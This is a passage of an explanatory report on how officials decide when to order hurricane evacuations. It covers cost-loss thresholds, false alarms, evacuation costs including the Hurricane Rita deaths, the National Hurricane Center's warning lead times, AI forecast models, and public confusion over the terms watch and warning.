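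Regnier and Harr compared this with a decision-maker who applies the simple rule every six hours without considering what the next forecast might bring. Planning for future forecasts lowered average costs by up to 6 percent at Norfolk and 8 percent at Galveston. The savings were largest for preparations that take between 24 and 60 hours, when a delay of 6 to 12 hours often brought useful information. Across 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about a quarter, but late preparations and hits on unprepared targets became slightly more common. This is an improvement in the model because costs and losses are added up in the same units, but an official responsible for lives may be less willing to accept it than a commander moving ships. The simulated forecasts also used only past storm tracks and were much less accurate than NHC's, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real county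 would save.

The value of waiting also varies from place to place. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr imagine a Category 3 hurricane that is 36 hours away and has a 30 percent chance of bringing hurricane-force winds. If it threatens Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much over the next 12 hours, so the official may as well order the evacuation now. If it threatens Norfolk, the forecast should improve a lot in the next 6 to 12 hours, because a storm there may veer out to sea. The official could wait 12 hours and order a faster evacuation if the storm kept coming. The simple rule would treat the two cities alike because the probability is the same.

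Regnier and Harr accept that officials usually cannot do the full calculation during a storm, because they would have to put numbers on every possible future forecast and every cost. Practicing the decisions beforehand may be a better option. MacKenzie and Regnier (2015), in *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces*, built a training program in which commanders in New Orleans follow a fictional storm from at least 120 hours before its expected landfall. They receive a new forecast for every six hours of the storm and decide each time whether to prepare, evacuate or wait.

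### Places that cannot wait

Officials in places that take longer to evacuate must decide earlier, when forecasts are less accurate. In the Florida Keys, where one highway leads to the mainland, state law limits building so that permanent residents can leave in about 24 hours. Louisiana's plan for the New Orleans area has people in the most exposed areas leave 50 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive, and others at 40 and 30 hours. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical lead time for evacuation decisions. Officials who need 72 hours must decide a full day before a hurricane watch is due.

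A region's clearance time varies with the circumstances of the evacuation. The *Storm Evacuation Forecast & Shelter-in-Place Scenarios Study* (Plan Hillsborough, 2022) calculates it for different scenarios in the Tampa area and examines the effects of interstate congestion and better communication. Clearance time also depends on how many people leave, and more people leave when the storm is stronger.

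*Community Response to Hurricane Threat* reports that nearly 30 percent of the local jurisdictions in its data told residents to evacuate before NHC issued a hurricane warning.

Early decisions mean many false alarms. Regnier and Harr set the threshold for action in their simulation low enough to catch 90 percent of the storms that hit, then counted how many storms that missed would also lead to action. With 24 hours' notice, these false alarms made up 36 percent of all threatening storms (those with more than a 1 percent chance of hitting) at Norfolk and 48 percent at Miami.

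Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008) gives figures that look much worse. With typical clearance times, officials who want no more than a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane hits must accept that at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90 percent. These percentages are higher than they would be as shares of all threatening storms, because they count only the storms that led to evacuations. Suppose 100 storms threaten a town and ten hit it. The town evacuates for nine of those ten and for 36 of the others. The false alarms are 36 percent of the threatening storms but 80 percent of the 45 evacuations.

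Whether a false-alarm rate of 76 percent is too high depends on C and L. If an evacuation costs 10 (C) and prevents a loss of 100 (L) when a hurricane hits, then 100 evacuations cost 1,000 and the 24 necessary ones prevent a loss of 2,400. In places where catching nine hurricanes out of ten means that more than 90 percent of evacuations are false alarms, 100 evacuations still cost 1,000 but prevent a loss of less than 1,000. Never evacuating would be better there, although a higher threshold, with more misses, might be better than either. If each necessary evacuation prevented a loss of 500, even a false-alarm rate of 95 percent would be acceptable.

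The other remedy is to make evacuation faster. Regnier estimated in 2008 that cutting the lead time for decisions from 72 to 48 hours in major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. Regnier's earlier simulation with Harr showed hardly any reduction in false alarms until the lead time fell below about 40 hours, which suggested that a city needing 60 hours to evacuate would gain little by cutting that to 50. But that simulation had little forecasting skill. When Regnier used NHC's actual forecasts from 2014 to 2018, each six-hour reduction between 72 and 48 hours lowered the false-alarm rate by more than 10 percent in some regions. The later result is better evidence because officials use those forecasts, and it makes extra road capacity look more worthwhile for cities that are slow to evacuate.

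### Readiness conditions at military bases

Towns rarely write down the probability at which they will act. US military bases have a more explicit system, called Tropical Cyclone Conditions of Readiness, which runs from condition IV to condition I as a storm approaches. It counts down to sustained winds of 50 knots (58 mph), which the military calls destructive. Sampson, Schumacher and colleagues (2012), in *Objective guidance for use in setting tropical cyclone conditions of readiness*, matched the conditions to probabilities from the wind model that NHC also uses:

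| Condition | Destructive winds could arrive within | Probability at which the guidance recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| IV | 72 hours | 5% |
| III | 48 hours | 6% |
| II | 24 hours | 8% |
| I | 12 hours | 12% |

Each condition has its own list of tasks. Condition IV may require little more than collecting emergency supplies, while the steps leading up to condition I are far more expensive and disruptive. At some bases they include flying out aircraft or sending ships to sea. The thresholds rise as the steps become more expensive, which is consistent with the cost-loss rule, and the stages let a base delay its largest expenses until the forecast has improved.

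Sampson and colleagues derived these thresholds from the probabilities at which NHC had issued past watches and warnings, giving priority to avoiding misses, rather than from measured costs. A threshold of 8 percent makes economic sense if preparing costs about a twelfth of what it saves, but that ratio probably differs between a base with expensive aircraft and one with a few storage sheds. Base commanders make the final decision and can take such differences into account. In a test on 113 cases, thresholds 50 percent higher reduced false alarms without lowering the hit rate, so the original thresholds may have been lower than necessary.

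A later model by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson, described in Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?*, tries to price more of the consequences. It includes injuries, at an average of $133,066 each, as well as evacuation costs and the loss of public trust after bad forecasts. Gulati and Sampson estimate that forecasts save about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases and more than $70 million at larger ones. Because the savings vary so much, one set of thresholds is unlikely to suit every base.

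### What an evacuation costs

For years, officials and researchers repeated a rule of thumb that evacuation costs a million dollars per mile of coast. Whitehead (2003), in *One Million Dollars per Mile?*, checked it by surveying North Carolina residents who had lived through Hurricane Bonnie in 1998. Whitehead estimated that evacuating the state's ocean counties would cost between $1 million and $50 million, depending on the storm and the evacuation orders, based on what households had spent and what they said they would do in other storms. The rule of thumb would put the cost at about $300 million, since North Carolina has about 300 miles of ocean coast.

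*The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) uses movement data from mobile phones to estimate what it cost people to leave before or during twelve hurricanes between 2018 and 2023. The total ranged from $11 million to more than $120 million per storm. Whitehead's range is $1.8 million to $91 million in 2023 dollars, so two different methods give broadly similar results. Gellman and colleagues consider their figures conservative because the estimates exclude expenses such as hotels.

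They also compared these costs with the value of the lives lost in each storm. On average, evacuation cost about a tenth as much. The comparison counts deaths that happened despite the evacuations, but the cost-loss rule needs the deaths that evacuation prevented, which nobody can observe directly. The result is therefore not a cost-loss ratio of 10 percent. A successful evacuation may leave so few deaths that this comparison makes it look like a waste of money.

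At $10 million per life, a common figure in such studies, an evacuation that costs $120 million is worth ordering at a 10 percent risk of a direct hit if it would prevent at least 120 deaths when the storm does hit. One that costs $11 million would need to prevent 11. Those thresholds are low for a large city exposed to storm surge. But this calculation leaves out people who die because they evacuate.

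### The evacuation before Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans. Between 2.7 million and 3.7 million people left the Houston area, according to Click2Houston's *Hurricane Rita* (2013). Traffic jams stretched for miles, and drivers ran out of fuel, food and water in extreme heat. Texas had no plan ready for opening the inbound lanes of two of the main interstates to outbound traffic (contraflow), and officials opened those lanes only more than a day into the mass evacuation. They first had to barricade more than 100 ramps to prevent head-on collisions, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*

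One bus was evacuating 38 passengers from a nursing home near Houston ahead of Hurricane Rita. It had been on the road for more than 14 hours when it caught fire south of Dallas, killing 23 people, according to The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations*. Rita came ashore just east of the Texas-Louisiana border. Its winds broke windows and cut power in Houston, but the city escaped major damage.

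Counts of the deaths from Hurricane Rita cover different areas and periods, but by any of them the evacuation killed dozens of people. Public Health Watch (2026) attributes 107 deaths to the evacuation and six deaths in Texas to the storm itself. The Texas Tribune reports that the state linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the hurricane reached Texas. The National Weather Service associated 49 deaths in the Houston area with the evacuation, some of them after the storm had arrived.

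With 107 deaths, the risk of dying for each person who left was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 35,000. That is small for an individual, but at $10 million per life the deaths add more than a billion dollars to the cost of the evacuation, far more than the travel costs in any of the estimates above. Counting only lives, if the chance of a direct hit is 10 percent, an evacuation that kills 107 people breaks even only if it would prevent 1,070 deaths in a direct hit. If the chance is 25 percent, it would need to prevent 428.

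Planning can lower that cost. If officials had opened the extra lanes a day earlier, fewer people would have spent the night in stationary cars. A family that leaves an area storm surge can't reach avoids relatively little danger but adds to the traffic, which raises C for everyone without adding much to L. Officials can therefore act at a lower probability if they evacuate only the areas at risk and persuade other people to stay at home.

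The calculation is different for frail people. Suppose moving a nursing-home resident carries a 1 percent risk of death, and staying carries a 5 percent risk if the hurricane hits. Moving is then safer only if the chance of a hit is above 20 percent. But nursing homes need more time to evacuate than most households, so their managers may have to decide before forecasters can tell whether the chance is that high.

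### Where the cost-loss model is weak

The model requires costs and losses in the same units, so deaths have to be given a dollar value. Suppose that leaving costs a person $2,000, and that anyone who stays has a 1 in 500 chance of dying if the hurricane hits. At $10 million per life, L is $20,000 and the threshold is 10 percent. At $5 million it is 20 percent, and at $20 million it is 5 percent. A disagreement about the value of a life can therefore change the decision more than a new forecast does. Officials who choose a threshold imply a value for a life even if they refuse to state one.

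Total costs also hide who pays them. WBHM's *1 reason people don't evacuate for hurricanes?* cites estimates by the economist Pallab Mozumder that evacuating has cost between $1,500 and $3,000 in recent hurricanes, up from $350 to $550, in today's money, twenty years ago. A family with savings may be able to absorb a $2,000 bill, while another may have to miss the rent. If $2,000 hurts the second family as much as $4,000 would hurt the first, its threshold is 20 percent instead of 10, and an order that makes sense for the county as a whole will come too early for them. Gellman and colleagues found that communities with higher incomes responded more strongly to mandatory evacuation orders, as one would expect if cost keeps some people at home. Free buses and shelters lower the cost for those least able to pay, which makes it reasonable for them to leave earlier.

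Officials bear different costs again. The person who orders an evacuation doesn't pay for a million tanks of petrol, but may lose an election over the outcome. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, a false alarm costs the community C, which is 10 in the earlier example. A miss costs it L − C, or 90, because the community suffers the loss but saves the expense of evacuating. An official whose only concern is blame will act when

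p > (blame for a false alarm) / (blame for a false alarm + blame for a miss)

If the public blames officials nine times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, officials will order evacuations when the risk reaches 10 percent, which is also the community's threshold. If it blames them 19 times as much, they will order evacuations at 5 percent, and the community will evacuate too often. If it blames them only four times as much, they will wait until the risk reaches 20 percent. False alarms may also harm the community by making people less willing to leave next time, and an official near retirement has little reason to consider that harm.

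Blame can shift after a single bad experience. Katrina showed vividly the danger of leaving too late, and three weeks later millions of Texans took to the roads ahead of Hurricane Rita. After Rita, Texan officials also had to consider the danger of evacuation itself. Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, decided against ordering an evacuation before Hurricane Harvey in 2017. When floods covered much of the city, he defended his decision by citing the risk of putting millions of people on the road.

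## Using better forecasts for earlier warnings or smaller warned areas

Cities that need two days or more to evacuate have to decide while the forecast is still poor. When forecasts improve, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) can help these cities by issuing alerts earlier, with no more uncertainty than before. Alternatively, it can keep the same timing and warn less coast, so that fewer people prepare for a hurricane that misses them. In 2010 NHC chose earlier alerts. Its forecasts have improved a lot since then, but the standard lead times have not changed.

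### What a gain in accuracy can buy

Take a storm whose hurricane-force winds will cover 60 nautical miles of coast, and suppose that NHC adds the average track error to each side. With the average errors of 2020 to 2024, an earlier warning has to cover more coast:

| Forecast made this far ahead (hours) | Average track error (nautical miles) | Warned coast (nautical miles) | Share of warned coast hit if the storm stays within the margin |
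|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 34 | 129 | 47% |
| 36 | 46 | 152 | 40% |
| 48 | 59 | 177 | 34% |
| 60 | 74 | 207 | 29% |
| 72 | 90 | 240 | 25% |

Each extra hour of notice adds two to three miles of warned coast. Real warnings would need to be somewhat larger, because the storm's centre arrives hours after the first strong winds. A warning with 36 hours' notice therefore relies on a track forecast longer than 36 hours.

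Suppose track errors fall by a fifth. NHC could still warn 36 hours ahead and cut the warned coast from 152 miles to 133. It could instead keep warning 152 miles of coast, but about 47 hours ahead, or split the gain and warn 142 miles 41 hours ahead.

The better choice depends on how long a place takes to evacuate. A town that can clear in 18 hours gains little from more than 36 hours' notice, and would benefit more from a smaller warned area that might leave it out. A city that takes 45 hours needs the earlier warning, because 36 hours' notice is too short even if the forecast is precise.

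### Warned areas before 2010

Jarrell and DeMaria's *An Examination of Strategies to Reduce the Size of Hurricane Warning Areas* found that the warned area on the US mainland gradually grew between 1967 and 1997, although track forecasts improved considerably. Forecasters may have added wider margins, or issued warnings with more than the 24 hours of lead time that was then standard.

Forecasts of where storms would come ashore had also improved less than average track errors suggested. Powell and Aberson (2001), in *Accuracy of United States Tropical Cyclone Landfall Forecasts in the Atlantic Basin*, studied storms that hit the United States from 1976 to 2000. Track errors for all Atlantic storms had been falling by 1 to 2 percent a year, but once they allowed for how difficult the storms were to forecast, they found no significant improvement in the predicted landfall position. The average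 error was 120 to 170 kilometres (65 to 92 nautical miles) for landfalls predicted 19 to 42 hours ahead.

Forecasts of landfall time were typically off by 11 hours, whether made 24 or 36 hours ahead. Powell and Aberson concluded that NHC could issue hurricane warnings 12 hours earlier without making their timing much less accurate, but it would have to warn larger areas. They also cautioned that evacuations would take longer as the coastal population grew, which could cancel out the benefit of better forecasts.

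By then, warnings had started to shrink. The average hurricane warning covered 455 miles of coast in the 1990s and 335 miles from 2000 to 2006, according to *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times* (Masters, 2010). Brennan's figure for 2000 to 2008 is higher, at 403 miles per storm, probably because some storms needed more than one warning.

At a million dollars per mile, the smaller warnings saved about $120 million each, or $3 billion for the 25 hurricane warnings of those seven years. But Whitehead's survey in North Carolina showed that this rule of thumb is doubtful. Masters mentions that the cost per mile in that state may be only a sixth as much. At that rate, the total saving would be $500 million.

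### The 2010 decision

On January 5, 2010, NHC announced that it would issue watches 48 hours ahead instead of 36, and warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24. The change took effect on May 15 in the eastern Pacific and June 1 in the Atlantic, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 10-01* (2010).

For hurricanes, the standard notice before hurricane-force winds increased by more than 12 hours. A hurricane warning had been due 24 hours before those winds, but the new lead time is counted back from the first tropical-storm-force winds. If these arrive nine hours before the hurricane-force winds, the standard notice is 21 hours longer than before. The practical gain was smaller because forecasters had already been issuing alerts earlier than the rules required.

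The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Issuance Criteria Changes for Tropical Cyclone Watches/Warnings* gives two reasons for issuing warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24. Average track errors had halved in 15 years, and the growing coastal population needed more time to prepare. Texas's main urban areas needed 28 to 34 hours to evacuate for a major hurricane, and the county around Savannah, Georgia, needed 30. Evacuations that began with a 24-hour warning would not finish in time, but those that began with a 36-hour warning would have 2 to 8 hours to spare.

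The main objection was that earlier warnings would cover more coast that the hurricane then missed. Even with the shorter lead times, only about a quarter of the warned coast was getting hurricane-force winds. Masters expected that share to fall, leading to more unnecessary evacuations and more complacency among people tired of false alarms.

Masters still supported the change because of the lives it could save. Hurricanes killed about 70 US residents a year around 1950, and the coastal population had since grown by a factor of 3.2, so the same death rate would have meant about 220 deaths a year. The actual long-term average was about 20, excluding deaths from the levee failures during Katrina. Masters valued the 200 lives saved each year at $1.2 billion. But this estimate covers all the progress in warnings and evacuations since 1950. It doesn't show how many more people would survive with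 another 12 hours' notice, which is needed to judge the 2010 decision.

Some emergency managers expected earlier warnings to have little effect on evacuation orders. In CBS News' *Hurricane Warnings to Come Earlier*, Clayton Scott, the chief hurricane planner for the Savannah area, said that watches and warnings helped with public perception but were "not terribly important for decision-making". His agency was prepared to order an evacuation with or without an NHC warning. But Jerry Sneed, who ran emergency preparedness in New Orleans, wanted every extra hour because the city was so difficult to evacuate.

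James Franklin, then NHC's chief hurricane specialist, thought an earlier federal warning could support local officials when they urged people to leave. This was probably the most useful effect of the change, since officials in cities that took a long time to evacuate already had to act before the warning. But Irene Toner, the emergency management director in the Florida Keys, told CBS News that many residents dismissed the danger unless they or their families had experienced it.

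The average length of coast under hurricane warnings since 2010 does not appear to be available, so any comparison with the earlier figures is a rough estimate. Track errors in 48-hour forecasts were about 50% larger in 2010 than in 2020 to 2024. If the same was true at other ranges, issuing warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24 would have increased the warned coast in the 60-mile example from 165 to 200 miles in 2010. Better forecasts have since reduced it to 152 miles. On this estimate, NHC now gives 12 hours more notice than before 2010 and warns slightly less coast.

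### Better track forecasts, weaker intensity forecasts

NHC's Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than the five-year average at every range. Cangialosi and colleagues also compare them with a simple model that uses only a storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. At 48 hours, NHC's average error was 53 nautical miles, 72 percent smaller than the model's 191. NHC still missed its official 48-hour target of 52 nautical miles by just over one nautical mile.

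Intensity forecasts did much worse. The average error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, against a target of 10, and errors from 60 to 120 hours were 40 to 50 percent above the five-year averages. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the missed target mainly to the large number of storms that strengthened rapidly. The 23 episodes of rapid intensification accounted for about a tenth of all forecasts. The simple statistical model used as a baseline also had errors up to 90 percent larger than usual, so 2025 was an unusually hard year to forecast, and the larger errors don't mean that forecasters had become less skilled.

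In each forecast period, a few storms with very large track errors, such as Philippe in 2023, raise these averages above the median, so an earlier warning based on average errors would still fail badly for some storms.

Further progress depends partly on research funding. WLRN's *Hurricane season arrives with new forecast tools, ongoing worries about research cuts* (2026) reports that the White House has proposed cutting a billion dollars from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NHC's parent agency, and abolishing NOAA's research office. Ben Kirtman, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Miami, warned that research can take years to restart after it is stopped quickly.

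### Google DeepMind's model

NHC first used AI weather models in its regular operations in 2025. These models learn patterns from past weather data instead of solving physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change, as conventional models do. The best AI model for hurricanes that season, from Google DeepMind, makes many forecasts of each storm and averages them.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the model's Atlantic forecasts with NHC's for the same storms and times. The model was not available for the first two storms of the season, so NHC's averages in this comparison differ slightly from its averages for the whole year.

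| Hours ahead | 24 | 36 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC track error (nautical miles) | 31 | 42 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| DeepMind track error (nautical miles) | 26 | 35 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| NHC intensity error (knots) | 9.3 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind intensity error (knots) | 9.4 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |

The DeepMind model's track errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than NHC's at lead times of 24 to 72 hours. Its 48-hour track forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's 36-hour ones, and that 12-hour gain equals the lead time NHC added to its warnings in 2010. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as NHC's, so the model helped much less with intensity, which is harder to forecast.

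The model has done even better in 2026. In data Franklin compiled through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind had smaller track errors than NHC and every other publicly available model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its five-day track errors were as much as 30 percent smaller than NHC's. Its intensity forecasts again roughly matched NHC's, while a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best on intensity. Two seasons of results make it harder to argue that track forecasts have nearly reached the limit of predictability.

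A forecast can have a smaller average error without being better for issuing warnings. DeepMind had the most accurate track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauai in September 2026, but they jumped back and forth from one run to the next. NHC moved its forecast steadily east, and Franklin thought NHC settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that NHC's forecasters accept slightly larger errors to keep their forecasts steady.

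NHC forecasters can also use DeepMind's forecasts as a guide while smoothing out the jumps. The model could make NHC's own forecasts more accurate, which could allow earlier alerts or smaller warned areas.

### Hurricane Otis

A good track forecast gives little extra notice if forecasters don't know how strong the storm will be. Before Hurricane Otis struck near Acapulco, Mexico, in October 2023, its winds rose from 63 to 167 mph in 21 hours, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *NOAA Should Assess Opportunities to Improve Hurricane Forecasts and Warnings* (2025). That is about three times the increase that counts as rapid intensification over a full day.

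Neither NHC nor the weather models forecast Otis's track or intensity accurately. The only reconnaissance flight reached the storm after it had become a hurricane, and its measurements showed forecasters that every model was wrong about the storm's strength and structure.

Suppose forecasters know exactly where a storm will come ashore but expect 60 mph winds and see little chance of a hurricane. They will issue a tropical storm warning 36 hours ahead. If they learn that the storm is becoming a major hurricane only 15 hours before the first strong winds, the hurricane warning can give only 15 hours' notice. A town that needs 18 hours to evacuate will still have people on the road when those winds arrive, and a better track forecast would not have helped.

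Otis isn't a clean example of this problem, because its track forecast was also poor. In 2025, NHC's track forecasts in the eastern Pacific set accuracy records at every range from 24 to 120 hours, yet Cangialosi and colleagues report that NHC underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico.

Forecasts of rapid intensification are improving. Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in 2025 with 185 mph winds. WLRN reported NHC's director, Michael Brennan, as saying that NHC had predicted the storm's rapid intensification "with exceptionally long lead times." Brennan said forecasters could not have done this five or ten years earlier, and that they were more accurate than the AI models as Melissa approached. But one success doesn't mean that NHC could have given the same notice for Otis.

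### The Inspector General's audit

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Inspector General, who audits NOAA, criticized NHC for not extending its lead times since 2010. Forecasts 72 hours ahead had become about as accurate as 48-hour forecasts were in 2010. If NHC accepted the same track error as in 2010, it could issue watches a day earlier.

Emergency management offices in two southeastern states told the auditors that watches and warnings generally came too late for evacuation decisions. They relied instead on NHC's five-day forecast cone, its 72-hour map of possible storm surge flooding and advice from local forecast offices. NHC officials said they had discussed issuing watches more than 48 hours ahead but had no formal plans to do so. They weren't sure that users wanted more notice, and they worried that less certain alerts would be less useful for making decisions.

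The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General recommended that the National Weather Service assess whether the alerts give enough notice, considering both what NHC can forecast and what emergency managers need, and revise them if necessary. It did not recommend a particular lead time. NOAA agreed, and said the National Weather Service was planning discussions with users and working to extend track and intensity forecasts from five days to seven. NOAA also said that issuing alerts for storms that have not yet formed had added an average of 18 to 21 hours of notice.

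The audit makes a good case for studying longer lead times, but a weaker one for adopting them. Two state offices are a small sample, and they already have other forecasts to use. The improvement in forecasts since 2010 has also been useful if NHC has used it to warn less coast. In the 60-mile example, a watch 72 hours ahead would cover 240 miles instead of 177. People in the extra 63 miles would have to start preparing for a storm that will probably miss them. But a city that needs 60 hours to evacuate would get an official alert before it had to start.

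NHC can't judge this tradeoff well without measuring how its alerts perform. The auditors examined its performance statistics for 2019 to 2023 and found none for watches and warnings. They used Tropical Storm Imelda, which formed off Texas in September 2019, to show what the official statistics leave out. NHC had not predicted that the storm would form, and issued its only tropical storm warning 18 minutes before a report of tropical storm conditions on the coast. Yet its three forecasts for Imelda were more accurate than the five-year average in the official statistics, because those covered only the period after the storm had formed.

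NOAA replied that the five deaths and most of the $5 billion in damage came from flooding, for which local offices had issued watches and warnings before the storm came ashore. The late wind warning may therefore have led to few deaths, if any. Even so, average track error can be low when a warning gives almost no notice. NOAA also agreed to a recommendation that it determine how best to measure the performance of watches and warnings.

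NHC might make its forecasts somewhat more accurate by scheduling aircraft better. The auditors found an average of 206 hours a year from 2020 to 2023 when no aircraft was scheduled to observe a storm, and 75 hours when NOAA and Air Force flights overlapped. They argued that moving some of the overlapping flights would fill part of the gaps. NOAA answered that nobody had studied in detail whether this would improve forecasts.

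### What NHC may change next

At a conference in April 2026, Berg said that NHC was investigating three changes to watches and warnings: using risk-based wording, adding wind gusts to the criteria, and making lead times longer or variable. The conference also included a session for feedback on future hurricane products.

Rewording the definitions could bring them closer to how forecasters make decisions. The word "expected" poorly describes warnings that include places with only about a one-in-ten chance of hurricane-force winds. A definition based on risk could make clear that a small chance of severe harm is enough for a warning.

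The current criteria are based only on sustained winds. If they included gusts, a warning could be correct for a town where gusts reached 74 mph but sustained winds did not. NHC might also have to issue warnings for more of the coast, depending on the gust speed it chose.

Variable lead times could let NHC warn earlier when a storm's track is unusually clear or when a city needs longer to evacuate. They would also make alerts harder to interpret. Residents who know that a warning usually means 36 hours can start planning at once, but if it could mean anything from 30 to 60 hours, they would first have to check when the winds are expected.

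None of these proposals was among the changes for 2026 that Jamie Rhome, NHC's deputy director, presented at the start of the season in the Travelers Institute's *Inside the National Hurricane Center*. The storm surge alerts introduced in Hawaii this year also use the 48- and 36-hour intervals. Rhome said forecasters sometimes spend an hour deciding whether and where to issue a watch or warning, more time than they spend on any other product.

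## How people respond to the two words and to false alarms

Many Americans cannot reliably tell a watch from a warning, but the National Weather Service has decided to keep both words. The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later alerts. Some tornado studies find that they do, others find no effect, and a study of two 1996 hurricanes found little effect.

### Telling a watch from a warning

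In early 2018 a consulting firm ran seven surveys for the National Weather Service and collected 7,492 responses. The two winter surveys gave people a term and asked them to choose among three definitions. The other five gave a definition and asked which term matched it. The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* (2018) reports these results:

| Survey | Respondents | Identified the watch | Identified the warning |
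|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storms, mild regions | 1,410 | 71% | 43% |
| Winter storms, cold regions | 1,298 | 69% | 44% |
| Severe thunderstorms | 1,501 | 44% | 57% |
| Tornadoes | 700 | 67% | 71% |
| Coastal flooding | 690 | 42% | 56% |
| Flash flooding | 841 | 50% | 65% |
| Other flooding | 1,052 | 44% | 44% |

The seven surveys average 55 percent for watches and 54 percent for warnings. Similarly, a University of Oklahoma study found that 58 percent of 769 residents of three states knew the difference, according to WUOT's *Do you know the difference between a severe weather "watch" and a "warning"?* (2016).

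Some of the right answers were probably guesses. If people who don't know a term pick one of three definitions at random, a third of them will be right. On that assumption, only about 15 percent of people in mild regions knew what a winter storm warning was, and about 56 percent knew what a watch was. The figure for watches may still be too high, because anyone who thinks every alert means "possible" would get the watch right by accident.

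People's answers about winter advisories, which cover less severe weather, were correct 14.5 percent of the time in mild regions and 17.4 percent in cold ones. Random guessing would have done better, so many people must have had a definite but wrong idea of what an advisory is.

None of the seven surveys asked about hurricanes. The closest, on coastal flooding, sampled only people living within ten miles of the coast in states from Maine to Texas, and fewer than half of them recognised a watch.

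Mistaking a hurricane warning for a watch is more dangerous than the reverse. Someone who makes that mistake may still be looking over the evacuation plan when it is time to leave, while someone who takes a watch for a warning may finish preparing twelve hours early, perhaps for a storm that turns away. Evacuation orders reduce the danger, since people can follow an order to leave zone A without knowing what either word means.

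### The Hazard Simplification project

Anthony Cavallucci, a meteorologist at the National Weather Service office in Morristown, Tennessee, told WUOT that the confusion was "a huge problem" and asked whether the words should change. His agency had been studying that question since 2014 in a project called Hazard Simplification. In the project's first focus groups, one participant said, "I don't know the difference between watch, warning, and advisory."

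The 2018 surveys also tested four replacements for the current terms, which run from watch through advisory and warning to emergency:

| | Lowest level | Second level | Third level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative | Outlook | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Second alternative | Notice | Alert | Warning | Emergency |
| Third alternative | Possible event | Moderate warning | Severe warning | Extreme warning |
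| Fourth alternative | Possible conditions | Level orange event | Level red warning | Level purple warning |

People read a series of messages about a developing storm or flood, written in either the current terms or one of the alternatives. After each message they chose a response, from doing nothing to taking protective action, and rated how likely they were to monitor the weather, prepare and act. The second and fourth alternatives did well for some messages, but the National Weather Service report called for more work before any change.

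All four alternatives to the National Weather Service's terms dropped "watch" and kept "warning", but the agency eventually decided to keep both and drop "advisory". According to the agency, a 2017 survey of organisations in 32 sectors found that "warning" was the term most embedded in their policies and "advisory" the least. The public also understood "advisory" least and often confused it with "watch". Later research found problems with colours and numbers.

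The National Weather Service decided in November 2020 to replace advisories with plain-language headlines, and a year later to put the hazard first in capitals. An example in its *NWS Hazard Simplification (Haz Simp) Project Update* (2023) is "SNOW: Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM". Most people in focus groups supported the change, but most also worried that the public might pay less attention without the word "advisory".

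Progress on the switch to plain language has been slow. The National Weather Service first said the switch would come no earlier than 2024, then no earlier than 2025, and promised at least six months' notice. Its *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* gives no date. Heat advisories were still among the agency's products in February 2026, when *Improving Public Understanding of Heat Terminology* (Olson, 2026) reviewed how well the public understood them. The project continues, with a survey on tsunami alerts this year.

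The National Weather Service has made smaller changes in the meantime. In October 2024 it renamed wind chill watches and warnings as extreme cold watches and warnings, according to WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024). It has also merged several overlapping flood and winter alerts.

Little of this affects hurricanes. Coastal residents will still receive watches and warnings, and the National Weather Service's Hazard Simplification Project exempts tropical cyclone advisories from the change. If the plan goes ahead, "advisory", the word people understand least, will disappear for light snow but remain for hurricanes, where it has a different meaning and NHC uses it even for Category 5 storms.

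### Two evacuations in one year

One objection to NHC's longer lead times in 2010 was that false alarms would make people ignore later ones, which is often called the cry-wolf effect.

In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter began interviewing residents at the entrances of large shops. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes the results for 271 people in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

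For Bertha, 42 percent left. For Fran, the stronger storm, 60 percent left, even though the first evacuation had turned out to be unnecessary. Dow also reports that 76 percent did the same thing both times. If the three figures describe the same people, they are enough to work out the rest:

| | Left for Fran | Stayed for Fran |
|---|---|---|
| **Left for Bertha** | 39% | 3% |
| **Stayed for Bertha** | 21% | 37% |

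Only the 3 percent who left for Bertha and then stayed for Fran behaved as the cry-wolf effect predicts. They were about one in fourteen of those who left for Bertha. Seven times as many people stayed for Bertha and then left for Fran.

This doesn't rule out an effect. Fran's strength may have hidden one, and there was no comparison group that faced Fran but not Bertha. Without the first evacuation, for example, 70 percent might have left. Two storms also can't show what happens after five or ten false alarms.

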